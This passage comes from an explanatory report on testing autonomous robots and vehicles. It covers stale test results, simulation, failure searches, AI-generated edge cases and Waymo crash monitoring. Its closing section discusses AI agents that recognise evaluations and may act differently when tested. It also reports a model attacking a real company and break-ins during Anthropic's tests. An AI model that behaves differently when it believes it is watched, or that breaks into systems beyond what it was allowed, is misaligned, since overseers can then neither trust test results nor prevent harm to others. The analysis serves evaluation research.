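In *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems*, Kaloudi and Li found a similar gap in the methods engineers use to analyse risk on paper. One of the four methods they compared considers only incidents in single components, so it would be little help with their example of two aircraft that collided over the Amazon without a catastrophic equipment failure. (They also say that no human error was the root cause, but investigators blamed mistakes by air traffic controllers.) A variant of STPA analyses interactions but cannot express uncertainty in numbers, while the other two methods handle uncertainty but not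 complex interactions. The comparison is based on judgements about an imagined drone swarm rather than a trial, but it suggests that a team needs more than one method.

### Results that expire

Even a good test result describes only one version of a system at one time. Suppose a company's cars drive 50 million miles a quarter and it releases new software every month. Each version then covers about 17 million miles. If a version causes no deaths in those miles, the rule of three shows only that it causes fewer than about 18 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit 16 times the human rate.

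Throwing away all the earlier evidence would be too strict, because most updates change only part of the software. The guidebook recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine what testers already know with new data. But someone still has to decide how much weight to give the old results, and a small change to one part can alter how it interacts with the others.

A system that keeps learning in use changes even without a software update. The guidebook's example is a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Testers might barely notice the change until the vehicle has to cross a ploughed field. New learning may also gradually overwrite what a system learned about emergencies in training if it rarely meets one in everyday use. The Department of Defense therefore regards test results for these systems as a snapshot of their behaviour at the time of testing.

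Test results can become out of date as a fleet grows, even if the software stays the same. Two robots form one pair and 40 robots form 780, so encounters that were too rare to matter in a trial may happen every hour in a full fleet. Waymo's cars started honking at each other all night only when dozens of them shared a car park.

Moylan adds that human drivers respond to the same situation in different ways, which dampens the overall effect, while identical machines respond alike. If one has a dangerous flaw, they all do. This also weakens the statistical evidence, because 500 identical robots passing the same open door are not 500 independent trials.

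### Simulation

Testing in real corridors and on real roads is too slow to provide the number of trials these calculations require, so engineers do much of their testing on computers. A simulator can run a robot through thousands of trips overnight, including some that would be dangerous to stage, such as a child running out from behind a bed. The Department of Defense recommends using the machine's actual software inside the simulator where possible. It holds that simulation should add to live testing and never replace it, partly because of the *reality gap*, the difference between simulated conditions and real ones. Some decision software also works properly only at normal speed, so running it faster makes the results less realistic.

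Moylan describes OmniCAV, a British project that built a virtual copy of a 32-kilometre loop of roads in Oxfordshire to test a driverless van. The team took its scenarios from accident records, insurance claims and STPA, which produced more than 3,000 scenarios for the driving system and more than 5,000 for the electronic brakes. To check the simulator, they planned to drive the real route, replay those trips in simulation and compare the two.

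Moylan argues that choosing critical scenarios in this way can reduce the billions of miles in the RAND calculation. This makes sense for finding faults, since most miles on an empty road reveal no faults. But hand-picked scenarios do not show how often a fault would occur in ordinary driving, and the RAND figures are about frequency. Moylan's paper reports no test results, so it is unclear how many faults the scenarios would have exposed.

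A pass in a simulator can also mislead if the system behaved safely for the wrong reason. Harel and colleagues imagine a factory vehicle that encounters two posts only slightly further apart than its width. It drives between them safely, but perhaps only because it mistook one for something else. They want test tools to record what a system perceived as well as what it did.

### Emergence that nobody modelled

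A simulator can show emergent behaviour that its builders did not model, as long as it includes everything that produces that behaviour. If it contains a corridor, two robots and the stop rule, the deadlock will appear even if nobody has thought of it. But the track that Harel and colleagues' vehicle wears in the grass will never appear in a simulator whose grass cannot wear out.

Moylan acknowledges that unidentified interactions limit what a virtual copy can reveal. Including every part does not solve this, because irrelevant parts slow the simulator and each part needs its own data and checking.

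A simulator can also produce emergent behaviour that is not real. Suppose two robots approach a doorway from opposite sides, and each gives way if they arrive at the same moment. If the simulator starts every trip exactly on the minute, ties may be common, and the robots will wait for each other for ever. In a hospital they would hardly ever arrive at the same instant, so an engineer could spend weeks fixing a problem that exists only in the simulation.

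Comparing the simulator with reality helps with both errors. The guidebook recommends comparing the spread of the results as well as the average. If simulated deliveries all take between four and six minutes, but 2 per cent of real ones take 20, something in the hospital is missing from the simulator. Testers can tell that something is missing before they know what it is, but only after it has affected a real delivery, so they have to keep comparing after release.

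### Searching for failures

Most random trips are uneventful, both in simulation and in real use, so testers use programs that search for failures. *Boundary testing* searches for the conditions at which a system changes from safe to unsafe. For example, a warehouse robot might stop in time when a person steps out two metres ahead but not one metre ahead. The program tries 1.5 metres, then keeps halving the range that contains the boundary. After ten runs it has located the boundary to within a millimetre, whereas testing every millimetre would take about 1,000 runs.

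With many conditions, the boundary is no longer a single point, and the program samples most heavily where the results change sharply. The guidebook recommends such searches partly because they work even when nobody understands the learned component inside the system, but they need a representative simulator. A search can also miss a separate pocket of failures. If the robot fails again at 3.4 metres, where a glass door interferes with its laser scanner, a search between one and two metres will miss that failure.

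Testers cannot estimate a failure rate from these searches. If a program finds 40 collisions in 1,000 runs, that does not mean the robot collides on 4 per cent of its trips, because the program chose difficult trips. The same bias rules out using the Good-Turing estimate here. A company needs ordinary, unselected trips to estimate risk, as well as targeted ones to find faults.

In *adversarial testing*, people or programs act as an opponent trying to make the system fail. A tester might discover, before a thief does, that standing in front of a delivery van stops it. *Failure path testing* is similar, but without the opponent. Testers feed the system invalid data, slow its network or cut off a service it relies on. A test with many cars and slow remote assistants might have revealed the problem that stranded Waymo's taxis in San Francisco.

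A successful attack proves that a weakness exists. An unsuccessful one proves much less, since a more patient or imaginative attacker might have succeeded.

All these searches need a definition of failure, such as a collision. Harel and colleagues also want detectors for behaviour that nobody has defined. Such a detector would search event logs or video and automatically produce a short description of anything the system did that isn't in its documents. At present, finding such behaviour depends on someone who happens to notice something odd while watching a simulation.

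Harel and colleagues concede that automating the detection of unexpected behaviour seems impossible without an adequate specification of it. One difficulty is that a program can't flag everything missing from a robot's documents, because they omit almost everything it does, such as passing a particular pot plant. A program that reported only rare events could miss recurring behaviour such as Waymo's nightly honking. The 2019 paper proposes these detectors without building one, so it gives no evidence that they would work.

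### Edge cases written by AI

An *edge case* is a rare situation near the limits of the conditions engineers designed a system for. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, used language models to invent such cases. They tested a simulated robot that must visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles. It had learned this by trial and error in 15 million randomly generated training runs.

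One language model writes four room layouts at a time. A second model criticises them, and the first revises them. A simulator then runs the robot through each layout 50 times. If the robot completes 45 or fewer of the runs, has more than 24 collisions, or reaches less than three-quarters of the tiles on average, the program prompts for similar layouts. Otherwise it prompts for layouts that differ from the recent ones. The whole process runs on a laptop.

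Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of these layouts with 512 from each of two random generators. The robot completed fewer runs and had more collisions in the AI's layouts. In one of the hardest, which had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point, it failed 22 of its 50 runs and had 89 collisions. The researchers also found that the robot cannot tell when it is boxed in. It either keeps trying until time runs out or pushes an obstacle out of the way. In ISO 21448's terms, an unknown hazard has become a known one, and the robot's developers can now correct it.

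The comparison probably makes the AI look better than it is. The AI usually chose the maximum of ten obstacles and twenty tiles, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit, while the random generators varied both numbers. Some of the extra difficulty may therefore come from clutter rather than clever placement. A random generator that always used ten obstacles and twenty tiles would have been a fairer comparison.

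This may also explain why the robot typically scored higher in the AI's layouts even though it failed more often, a result that puzzled the researchers. The robot earns a point for every correct tile, so a layout with twenty tiles offers more points. The researchers suggest instead that some revised layouts became too easy.

The AI's layouts also covered less of the room, because it favoured patterns such as circles, arcs and blocking lines. One of the random generators produced a very difficult layout by chance. Hodge and colleagues sensibly recommend both methods, random layouts for coverage and the AI's for difficult cases. Their room contained one robot and obstacles that never moved by themselves, so neither method could have revealed a deadlock between robots. They plan to add moving obstacles.

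### Monitoring after release

Only real use exposes a system to everything that affects it, including factors nobody anticipated. It also provides far more trials than a test programme can. For vehicles, deaths are too rare to give quick answers, but crashes of all kinds are common enough to compare their rates.

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. At those rates, Waymo's cars had about 64 crashes over the full distance, and human drivers would have had about 203. Chance could easily shift a count of 64 by 16 in either direction, but it could not plausibly explain a gap that large.

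The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities, and Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) notes that in one of them, Austin, Waymo's cars crashed more often. This may be chance, if the cars had driven few miles there, or it may mean that a good record in one city does not carry over to the next. The data ended in 2024, and most of Waymo's driving has taken place since then, with newer software and in more cities.

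According to Waymo's more recent figures, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries through March 2026 than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Waymo (2026) later estimated that its cars had spared at least 841 people an injury. These are the company's own calculations, though they point the same way as the independent study.

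Monitoring has two serious drawbacks. It covers only what somebody counts, so a crash rate would not have included the honking or the ambulance that a stalled taxi delayed for 40 minutes. The public also bears the risk while the company collects data. Runtime assurance may reduce the harm in the meantime if its designers chose the right limits.

### Systems that recognise a test

Every estimate based on tests assumes that the system behaves the same way in testing as in use. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI agent built on a language model may detect that its instructions and the files around it look artificial even though nobody trained it to look for tests. During evaluations, some recent models have generated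 text suggesting that they might be in a test.

An agent that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently as a result, but testers can no longer assume that it behaves the same way in tests as in real use. This can make a large test record much less informative. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test runs without doing anything harmful. The rule of three puts its rate of harmful behaviour below 0.1 per cent. But if it suspected a test in 90 per cent of the runs, and suspicion affects its behaviour, only the other 300 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Those runs can establish only that the rate is below 1 per cent.

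When a model suspects that it is being tested, testers cannot correct their results by assuming that it behaves better than usual. A model that wrongly believes it is in a test may do more harm than one that knows nothing about tests. When Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, it assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

Records of real use avoid some of the problems with testing, but they reveal a catastrophic behaviour only after it has happened. Developers can instead make tests more realistic by using genuine data, working tools and an open internet connection. This removes clues that a system is being tested, but also the protection of a simulation, as the break-ins during Anthropic's tests showed.
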